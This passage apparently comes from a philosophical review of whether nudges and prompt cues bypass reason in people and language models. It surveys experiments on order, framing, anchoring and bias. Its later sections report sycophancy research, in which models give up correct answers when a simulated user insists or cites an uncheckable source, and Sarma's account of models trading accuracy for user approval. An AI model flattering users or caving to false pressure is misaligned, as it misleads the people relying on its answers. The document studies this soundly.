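The researchers also gave people both versions of a slightly changed disease problem. The roughly 20% who showed a framing effect rated answering the two versions differently at 1.3 on a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), compared with 0.1 for the others. These figures exclude nearly half the participants, who failed a check that they understood the arguments in the experiment. People who have just given two different answers also have a motive to call that reasonable. Still, the results make it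 hard to say that everyone who shows a framing effect would disown its cause. On Doris's test, whether a given wording defeats someone's agency could therefore vary from person to person.

### Do people recognize a recommendation?

Douglas accepts that nudges often express recommendations, but doubts that people usually recognize them, because recognizing a recommendation requires being sensitive to whether anyone has made one. He imagines a person who finds receipts on the ground and always assumes that somebody dropped them to recommend the shop. If someone did once leave a receipt for that purpose, the person would interpret it correctly only by luck.

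The evidence Douglas cites suggests that people often lack this sensitivity. In a study of food placement at a train station, only 3 of 91 people exposed to the nudge correctly identified it afterward. Telling people the reason for the placement did not change the effect, and studies of other nudges gave similar results. Douglas argues that if people followed a nudge because they took it as a recommendation, one might expect it to work better once its purpose was clear.

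However, disclosure is a poor test if people already assume that an arrangement reflects somebody's advice, because telling them so gives them little new information and the effect should stay about the same. Likewise, the person with the receipts would act no differently if someone confirmed that a receipt was a recommendation. A better test is to take the information away and see whether the effect shrinks.

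*From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 people. They tested whether framing effects weaken when listeners have less reason to read a hint into the speaker's choice between equivalent descriptions, such as a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing. In some versions, the speaker seemed to have less freedom to choose the description. In others, the speaker and listener were competitors, so the listener had less reason to trust any hint. Competition consistently weakened the framing effect. Limiting the speaker's choice weakened it only sometimes, mostly when the same people saw both descriptions.

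These results partly support both sides. People give less weight to a description when the speaker may want to mislead them, which is hard to explain if framing works only as an automatic reaction to pleasant or unpleasant words. But they are less sensitive to whether the speaker could choose the words. That sensitivity is closer to what Douglas requires, because a speaker who has to use certain words recommends nothing by using them. Competition could also have made people more careful in general, in which case the smaller effect would not show that they had interpreted the speaker's choice of words.

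Research on defaults is similarly mixed. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) found that people's readiness to accept a default depended on how closely their interests matched those of the person who set it, and on how good their own information was. Both findings fit the idea that people treat a default as advice. But people were also more likely to follow a default than equally informative explicit advice, so something besides the information must contribute to the effect. It could be the effort saved by leaving things as they are, which may be a good reason to accept a default when little is at stake, or a tendency that has nothing to do with reasons.

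### The thirst drug

Douglas also argues that the defenses may cover cases they should not. He imagines a cool prison cafeteria where prisoners drink too little water. The staff spray the air with a hormone that the body produces when it is short of water, and some prisoners become thirsty enough to take a drink they would not otherwise have taken. The prisoners know about the spray and why it is used, but they have nowhere else to eat. Intuitively, spraying the hormone does not treat them as rational agents.

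On Schmidt's account, it is hard to say what is wrong with the spray. Thirst usually leads people to drink when they need to, so the spray does not use an irrational process. It also makes thirst serve the prisoners' health better in a room where they would otherwise drink too little. The spray therefore makes the prisoners more rational by the same standard that justified putting healthy food at eye level.

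The fact that the drug works through chemistry doesn't distinguish it from persuasion, because every influence has a physical stage. If a member of staff tells a prisoner that spinach is full of vitamins, the words have to move the prisoner's eardrums before they can persuade him. The fact that persuasion ends in a decision doesn't distinguish it from the drug either, because the prisoners might think carefully about their thirst before deciding to drink.

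A more promising objection is that telling people about vitamins gives them a reason, while spraying them with a hormone does not. But moving food to eye level does not obviously give people a reason either, so defenders of nudging would need Levy's argument that it does. Douglas doubts that people recognize nudges as recommendations, so he considers a weaker version, in which a nudge might give someone a reason if it expresses that they have one and their response depends on whether they really do. Putting healthy food at eye level could meet both conditions if it prompted people to think about what they should eat.

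The drug can meet the same condition. The staff spray it because they believe the prisoners have a reason to drink. If it also works much better on prisoners who are short of water, the prisoners' response depends on how much they need to drink, as the weaker version requires. Douglas concludes that defenders of nudging must either find a relevant difference or accept that some brain interventions without consent treat people as rational agents. He presents this as a challenge to both sides, because opponents of such interventions must also explain why those interventions are wrong.

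The intuition behind the example may have more than one source. Spraying a drug at people who cannot leave may violate their right to control their own bodies, as Douglas notes, and this would be objectionable even if it left their reasoning intact. But the example still shows a gap in the defenses. A process can be useful and sensitive to a person's needs without involving any judgment about what to do. Sweating, for instance, serves people's ends and depends closely on how hot they are, but nobody would call it a response to reasons in the sense that matters for agency.

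One way to fill the gap is to ask whether the influence depends on what the person takes the cue to mean. A prisoner who learns that the staff were wrong about the vitamins in the spinach loses a reason to choose it, and may choose something else. The drug would cause just as much thirst if the prisoner learned that the staff were wrong about the need for water, although the prisoner could decide not to drink. To test food placement in the same way, researchers could tell people that the shelves were arranged at random. If people still favored the food at eye level as much as before, the placement would resemble the drug more than the advice.

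### What survives of the two positions

By this standard, framing effects are too varied to support either general claim. The best evidence that people are responding to reasons comes from descriptions of a single object, such as a player's shooting record, because people draw sensible inferences from them and those inferences can reproduce the effect. The evidence is much weaker for the disease problem. People with imprecise values may be excused for choosing either option there, and so for reversing their choice, but this doesn't explain why the wording determined which option they chose. The wording may have highlighted a goal the person really has, or it may have changed the choice without giving them any reason.

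The ballot-order effect is probably several different effects. Some voters stop at the first acceptable candidate, which is a reasonable shortcut. Others number the list at random or from the top, and may have no preference to express. The rest come to prefer a candidate because of the candidate's place on the ballot. In Australia, officials draw the order by lot, so these voters are responding to something that carries no information about the candidates. If they would still respond to it after learning this, Levy's claim that they are following an implicit recommendation is much less convincing, and Doris's description of them is more accurate.

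Even then, the conclusion would apply to only one decision. Reasons-responsiveness is a capacity, and a person can have it without using it every time. Someone who picks the first name on the ballot in a local election they know nothing about may still change their vote in a national election after learning that a candidate has lied. Doris could reply that people use the capacity less often than they suppose, but that would require evidence of how often such cues decide choices people care about, which an effect concentrated among voters with little information does not provide.

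## Do these effects show that prompting works mechanically?

Order, format and framing effects show that some features of a prompt change models' answers without giving a reason for the change. They do not show that prompts in general work this way, because a model can respond to the content of a question and still favor the first option when the choice is close. People have similar biases, so bias alone cannot rule out rational agency in models, but the similarity does not show that models have it. Experiments that change the reasons in a prompt, or state that a cue is random, test more directly whether models respond to reasons, and their results so far differ from model to model.

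### From some prompts to all

The argument that prompting works mechanically has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Irrelevant cues, such as the order of the options, change models' outputs.
2. When an irrelevant cue changes an output, the model is not responding to reasons.
3. Ordinary prompts, including those that contain good reasons, affect outputs through the same process.
4. Therefore, ordinary prompts also bypass reason.

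The evidence for the first premise is strong, although scoring, chance and changes in meaning inflate some measured effects. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 sets of runs in which models chose between two texts, one of them written by a model. The share of choices that depended on which text came first ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%.

The second premise is too strong. If Levy is right that people take defaults as implicit recommendations, a model might do something similar, and it would then be responding to a reason, though perhaps a bad one. Extra spaces in a prompt give no such reason, but even a cue like that may determine only part of a choice. Suppose a model picks the first of three hotels, and the third is far too expensive. The order of the list may explain why it picked the first hotel over the second, while the price explains why it did not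 pick the third. The experiments support a narrower premise, that the difference between the two outputs is not a response to reasons.

The third premise is ambiguous. It is true in the sense that the same network computes every token, whatever the prompt contains, but the same brain also handles both good arguments and misleading ones. To support the conclusion, the premise would have to mean that a prompt's content affects the output in the same way whether or not it is a reason for that output. Experiments on irrelevant cues cannot establish this because they keep the reasons fixed. For example, reordering a list of hotels does not test how the model would respond if one hotel's price doubled.

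Irrelevant cues also appear to influence answers more on some tasks than on others. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) compared models' answers under two random orders of the options. The answers agreed on at least 95.6% of items when the options were unordered categories, but on only 58 to 78% when the options formed a scale, so that neighboring ones were similar.

A model can have a consistent preference even when order has a large effect on its choices. In one set of runs in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, order decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices about product descriptions it had written itself. The model picked the model-written text in 63% of all trials, but in 83% of the cases where it made the same choice in both orders. But a consistent preference is not necessarily a reasoned one, since a model may favor a writing style that has nothing to do with the product.

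Better evidence against the third premise comes from experiments that change something relevant. In Kunievsky and Evans's truck question, Llama 3.3 70B's answers depended mostly on the number of boxes, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly depended on it. Since even two models from the same family can differ in this way, a premise about all ordinary prompts and all models is unlikely to be true.

### The comparison with people

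The parity reply is another objection to the argument. People also show order, framing and anchoring effects, so if being open to irrelevant influence were enough to rule out rational agency, people would not be rational agents. Since they are, such openness cannot be enough to rule it out. Someone who agrees with Doris could answer that people exercise agency less often than they suppose. That would save the argument, but only by extending its conclusion to much of human behavior.

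The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued in 2024 that language models do not think, because a thinker's inferences must be mostly correct. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) objects that a bad inference is still an inference. A student whose proof contains a faulty step has still reasoned, though badly. By the same logic, an irrational model must be thinking. But this point cannot show that models think, because a biased output might not come from an inference at all.

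The parity reply has similar limits. We have plenty of evidence that people are agents besides how they perform in bias experiments. They carry out plans over years, give up beliefs when the evidence contradicts them, and demand and offer justifications. Whether comparable behavior in models is evidence of agency is part of the dispute.

Some effects are also larger in models than in people. Huang and colleagues judged that most of their 11 models showed at least as much anchoring as people, although GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 fell below the human range the paper cites. The larger an effect is, the less room it leaves for reasons to influence the answer. If a preference for the first option determines 8% of choices, reasons can still affect the other 92%, but if it determines 84%, they can affect at most 16%.

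Levy's defense of nudges is hard to extend to every cue, because nobody could plausibly take an extra space as a recommendation. This is less of a problem for the parity reply, which requires only that people, too, are sometimes open to influences that give them no reason to judge differently, as they can be with tiredness or background noise.

Similar behavior can also have different causes. Valencia-Clavijo warns against treating similarities between models and people as evidence of the same underlying process, and models can learn human errors from human writing. More importantly, the parity reply removes an objection but gives no evidence of agency, because things without agency are also open to irrelevant influence. For example, a kick can make a vending machine drop the wrong snack.

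### Responsiveness as a pattern

Fischer and Ravizza explain how an agent can respond to reasons in general and still fail to do so in a particular case. Their explanation is part of their theory of the control that moral responsibility requires. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) summarizes the theory's two conditions for this control: the process behind a decision must respond to reasons, and it must be the agent's own.

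We judge whether a process responds to reasons by asking what it would do in other situations. A process is weakly responsive if, in at least one possible situation, it would recognize a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility also requires the agent to recognize reasons in an understandable pattern, even if the agent does not always act on them. Someone who would refuse a train ticket at $100 because of the price, but would see no objection to paying $200 for it, does not show such a pattern.

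An invented example shows how an order effect can fit into a regular pattern. Suppose a model chooses between a train and a bus, and only the train fare varies. With no order effect, its odds of choosing the train would fall from 50:1 at a fare of $20 to 1:50 at $100. Listing the train first doubles these odds, and listing it second halves them. The table shows the share of runs in which the model picks the train.

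| Train fare | Train listed first | Train listed second |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 99% | 96% |
| $40 | 91% | 71% |
| $60 | 67% | 33% |
| $80 | 29% | 9% |
| $100 | 4% | 1% |

Raising the fare across the whole range reduces the average share from about 98% to 2%, so the model's choices depend on the price even though there is an order effect at every fare. Testing only the $60 fare would show an order effect of 33 percentage points and no sign that the price mattered.

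But a spreadsheet formula could produce the same table, and nobody thinks a spreadsheet acts for reasons. The dispute about models is largely over what else, if anything, a model needs besides such a pattern to count as acting for reasons.

### The case for weak responsiveness

*Against Coercion* takes the functionalist view that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, whether in a brain or a computer. On this view, a model that identifies considerations, weighs them and changes its behavior accordingly is responding to reasons. *Against Coercion* argues that current models already do this to some degree. Their developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. Someone asked to comment on a friend's mediocre novel, for example, has to compromise between perfect honesty and perfect helpfulness. No fixed rule covers every such case, so a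 model that handles them well must keep track of what the user wants and why. The paper then asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could not respond to its own.

That last step needs more support. A translator can follow a speaker's reasons without sharing them, and a model might likewise represent a user's reasons without having aims of its own. Weak responsiveness is also easy to satisfy, since one suitable case is enough. The paper treats it as only one of five features of full digital agency. The others include initiating action and having a stable personality, and the paper expects these mainly of future systems. Its claim about current models is therefore compatible with many local failures, but it credits the models with much less agency than people have.

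### Three arguments against agency in models

Keshet accepts that free will may consist in responding to reasons, but argues that models do not evaluate reasons, recognize them as reasons or stand by their outputs as commitments. A thermometer's reading of 22°C means something to the people who read it but not to the thermometer, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's words. In one conversation, a model might generate the claim that people ought to keep their promises, and in another, a justification for breaking them, without treating either as binding. Keshet extends the argument to reasoning models because they generate their intermediate steps the same way as any other text.

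Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, which may require more than responding to reasons. A young child can put on a coat because it is cold without being fully answerable for what she does. Keshet's claim that models follow statistical correlations instead of reasons assumes that a model cannot do both. A description of a person's neurons would not mention reasons, but the person may still have acted for one. Keshet also claims that nothing a model produces has meaning for the model. This does not rely on the same assumption, but it would apply equally to a model with no biases, so experiments on irrelevant cues neither support nor undermine it.

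Gottlieb and colleagues offer a more specific argument that prompts cannot give models reasons. They distinguish inference from association, in which one thought simply triggers another. Someone who gets sick after eating a certain fish may feel nauseated by its smell even after learning that poison caused the sickness. Smelling the fish many times without getting sick can break the link, as can coming to associate the smell with something pleasant. They conclude that if only experiences like these, and not reasons, can change a step from one thought to another, the step is probably an association.

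They compare further training on text to repeated exposure to the smell without the sickness, and training on human ratings to attaching a good or bad feeling to a response. They argue that a model can act on a reason in a prompt only if it believes that reason. For example, a prompt stating that Baltimore is not in Texas contains a reason to stop calling it the capital of Texas. But they take beliefs to be stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a prompt doesn't change the weights, so in their view it can't give the model a new belief. They conclude that models, if they think at all, probably think only by association.

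The argument is weak where it claims that a model cannot gain a belief while its weights stay the same. A person with severe amnesia who hears that it is raining can fetch an umbrella, even if no lasting memory forms. *Against Coercion* cites Beckmann and Butlin (2026) for the view that a model's internal states carry beliefs and intentions forward within a conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues also grant that models can learn from a prompt in a way that does not look much like association. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. If a prompt can convey a rule without changing the weights, it is hard to see why it could not convey a temporary belief.

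*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) argues that no system trained to maximize a score on human preferences can be an agent. Sarma holds that an agent must treat some boundaries as absolute and be able to stop when something threatens them. A pilot whose instruments contradict one another can refuse to continue, while an autopilot keeps calculating from meaningless data. Training on human feedback combines accuracy, politeness and safety into one score. If accuracy adds 100 points to that score and pleasing the user can add 101, the system will give up accuracy, which is how Sarma explains sycophancy. Sarma also cites cases where the framing of a prompt determines a model's conclusion and the written reasoning merely justifies it.

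However, this score shapes the model's weights only during training. The finished model computes probabilities for the next token, not the score. *Against Coercion* warns against confusing what a training process rewards with the mechanism it produces. Evolution favored traits that helped people reproduce, but people don't make every decision to maximize their number of children. Sarma replies that a trained refusal is still only a weighted tendency, which is why a cleverly worded prompt can overcome it. That may be true of current refusals, but it does not show that training on a score could never produce anything firmer.

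The symptoms Sarma lists are not distinctive either, since people also flatter others and invent justifications for choices they have already made. Sarma argues that people have the capacity to stop and sometimes fail to use it, while models lack it. Evidence of bias doesn't show whether a model lacks this capacity or fails to use it, so the argument depends on its claim about architecture. It also sets a higher standard than Fischer and Ravizza do, since a person who would give up any value for enough in return might be unprincipled but could still respond to reasons.

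### Irrational or not subject to rationality at all

These effects leave open whether an inconsistent model is irrational in the way a person can be. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish irrational from arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she violates a norm that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it.

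Hofweber and colleagues focus on coherence norms, such as the requirement not to believe both a statement and its negation. These norms apply to beliefs, and a belief is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model that has had only its initial training are instead judged by how well they predict the training text. That text is full of contradictions, so there is no reason to require the model to be coherent. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give a model's internal states the function of being true, which would make them beliefs subject to coherence norms. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false.

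On this account, the same order effect could be a failure of rationality in a model trained to be truthful, but would not be one in the original GPT-3, which had no such training. The comparison with human bias makes most sense for models trained to be truthful, because calling a person biased assumes they should have judged differently. But coherence is only one part of rationality. Hofweber and colleagues set aside the norms for responding to evidence and other reasons, so their argument does not show that any model responds to such reasons.

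They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a statement:

credence = P(assent) / [P(assent) + P(dissent)]

Here P(assent) is the total probability of answers such as "yes" and "sure" when the prompt asks whether the statement is true, and P(dissent) is the same for answers such as "no". If a model assigns 70% to assent, 20% to dissent and 10% to evasive replies, its credence is 0.7 / 0.9, or about 78%. For a model to be coherent, its credences in a statement and its negation must add up to 100%.

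Bias toward an answer word complicates this measure. Suppose a model's measured credence is 40% in "the bridge is safe" and 40% in "the bridge is not safe". These add up to 80%, which could mean that its beliefs are incoherent, or that it is evenly divided and has a slight bias toward the word "no", like the one Huang measured in some models. Repeating the questions with neutral labels in place of "yes" and "no" would help distinguish these explanations.

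### What each reading predicts

The two readings predict different results when researchers change the reasons or the information about a cue. The table lists four tests. In it, the mechanical reading is a claim about behavior, because no pattern of answers could refute Keshet's view that a model's words mean nothing to it.

| Test | Mechanical influence | Response to reasons |
|---|---|---|
| State that the order or number is random | The cue's effect stays about the same | The effect shrinks toward zero |
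| Strengthen the reasons against an answer | The answer changes no more than after other edits of similar size | The answer changes more often as the reasons get stronger |
| Make the model less confident | Random and informative cues both gain influence | Only informative cues gain influence |
| Replace a reason with an irrelevant sentence of equal length | The sentence has about the same effect as the reason | The effect disappears |

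Asking a model to explain its choice is not a good substitute for these tests, because the request can act as a cue that changes the choice. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment on attitudes to affordable housing, asking for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices.

### Telling a model that a cue is random

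Jhang ran something close to the first test, using 32 everyday decisions between two options. Models estimated the probability that a given option was better for the person in the story. In some versions, one option was described as a default that someone had set at random. In others, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended one option. The effect of each cue is the model's estimate when the cue favors the given option minus its estimate when the cue favors the other. If a model estimates 70% when the adviser recommends the given option and 40% when the adviser recommends the other, the effect is 30 percentage points.

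Jhang tested six configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3-8B. Informed advice moved the estimates by more than 5 points in all six, and its average effects were large. Several of the average effects of random defaults were small, and none of the planned tests confirmed an effect, though this does not prove that there was none. These results are what we would expect if the models gave weight to informative cues and little to random ones. But Jhang did not include a default with no explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much the word "random" reduced the effect. The adviser's recommendation and the default also differed in other ways besides their source.

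Jhang's anchoring results show that the answer can depend on the model. Qwen3-8B's estimates almost completely followed numbers that the prompt described as random, which fits the mechanical reading, while gpt-oss-120b's estimates hardly moved.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested a related instruction, to disregard information that should not matter. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each had eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, and a blinded version that mentioned neither. They measured the odds of "yes" against "no". For GPT-4.1, adding race and gender typically changed these odds by a factor of about 47 in one direction or the other. (If a model is already almost certain, even a change of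 this size may not alter its answer.)

GPT-4.1's answers moved further from the blinded ones, to a typical factor of about 10,000, when it was told to estimate what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender. The added text itself may have caused some of this increase, because the researchers compared every condition with the same 65 blinded prompts, which lacked the instruction. The instruction also made "yes" more likely overall. It reduced the differences between groups in some cases, but both models still favored Black applicants.

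If a cue still affects a model's answers after the model is told the cue is random, that is not clear evidence for the mechanical reading, because people also struggle to ignore information they know they should disregard. Someone who knows how an election turned out, for example, finds it hard to reconstruct what they would have predicted beforehand. Similarly, a model may recognize that the cue should carry no weight but be unable to work out what it would have answered without it. If the statement reduces the cue's effect, the result is easier to interpret, as long as adding other sentences does not cause the same reduction.

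Christian and Mazor also let the models send a question to a fresh copy of themselves that had not seen the person's race or gender. The models mostly adopted the copy's decision. They may have done so for a good reason, since the copy had the right information for a fair decision, or they may follow any answer in the prompt. Giving the models a decision from a copy that had seen the person's race would help to distinguish these explanations.

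### Changing whether the pressure is justified

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, varied whether the model had a reason to change its answer. They first asked seven models each question several times and kept the questions that each model answered consistently, whether correctly or not. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the correct answer if it had been wrong. The user applied the same kinds of pressure in both cases, such as insisting, claiming authority or citing a source.

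They used a measure from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two situations apart from a general tendency to respond in one way:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of correct challenges to which the model gives in, F is the same share for wrong challenges, and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A model that gives in to 98% of correct challenges and 84% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.1, and so does a model that gives in to 16% of correct challenges and 2% of wrong ones. The second model gives in much less often but is no better at telling correct challenges from wrong ones. A model that gives in equally often to both kinds of challenge has a d′ of zero, as one would expect if only the pressure mattered.

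Only the two GPT-6 models were good at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones. When a challenge cited a source that the model could not check, five of the seven models became more likely to give in, and four of them became worse at telling the two kinds of challenge apart. More forceful wording had little effect. An instruction to change an answer only on verifiable grounds mostly changed how readily models gave in, and made only one model better at telling the challenges apart.

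Basta and colleagues do not treat a high d′ as direct proof that a model recognizes a valid correction. When a model is wrong, the correct answer may already be its close second choice, so that a small push in any direction favors it. The researchers included a neutral request to double-check the answer, which shows how often a model changes its answer without pressure. If the user's argument improves discrimination beyond this baseline, there is stronger evidence that the model is responding to reasons.

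In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents and were allowed to change an account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five models never broke this rule under pressure, including some that had readily given up correct answers in the first experiment. A clear rule and a fact they could check apparently helped those models resist pressure that had worked without them. But an agent that refused every request would also never break the rule, so it matters just as much whether a model serves verified users.

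Models can also identify a reason and then fail to act on it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models read a discussion among four disagreeing sources, one of which supported its claim with an impossibly precise statistic. Even when the models noted in their reasoning that the statistic looked fabricated, they endorsed that source. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, they seemed to recognize a reason to distrust the source without reacting to it. People do this too, as when a smoker accepts that smoking is dangerous but keeps smoking.

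### Confidence and equally long sentences

Varying a model's confidence is informative only when combined with information about the anchor. Owusu and colleagues note that less confident models are easier to anchor, but this would be expected whether models weigh the anchor as evidence or respond to it mechanically. The two explanations can be distinguished only when the prompt states that the anchor is a random number. If such an anchor gained influence as a model became less confident, the model would not be weighing evidence. Jhang varied the source of the anchor, and Owusu and Feldman examined confidence, but a decisive experiment would vary both.

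*Who Flips?* (2026) comes close to running the test that uses equally long sentences. It gives seven frontier models arguments against their answers to exam questions, and varies the arguments' length, which model wrote them, and whether the prompt presents them as the tested model's own earlier work. Varying the length shows whether longer arguments are more persuasive, but longer arguments usually also contain more apparent reasons. Replacing each argument with an irrelevant passage of the same length would separate the effect of length from that of content.

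A true statement about the same subject that has no bearing on the answer would be a better control than a sudden paragraph about gardening, which might make a model treat the question as a trick or lose track of it. If a good argument changed the answer in 40% of runs and the control passage changed it in 35%, most of the argument's apparent effect would come from adding text. If the control changed it in only 5%, most of the effect would come from the argument's content. A third version with a bad argument in equally persuasive language could then show whether the model responds to the argument's quality or only to its style.
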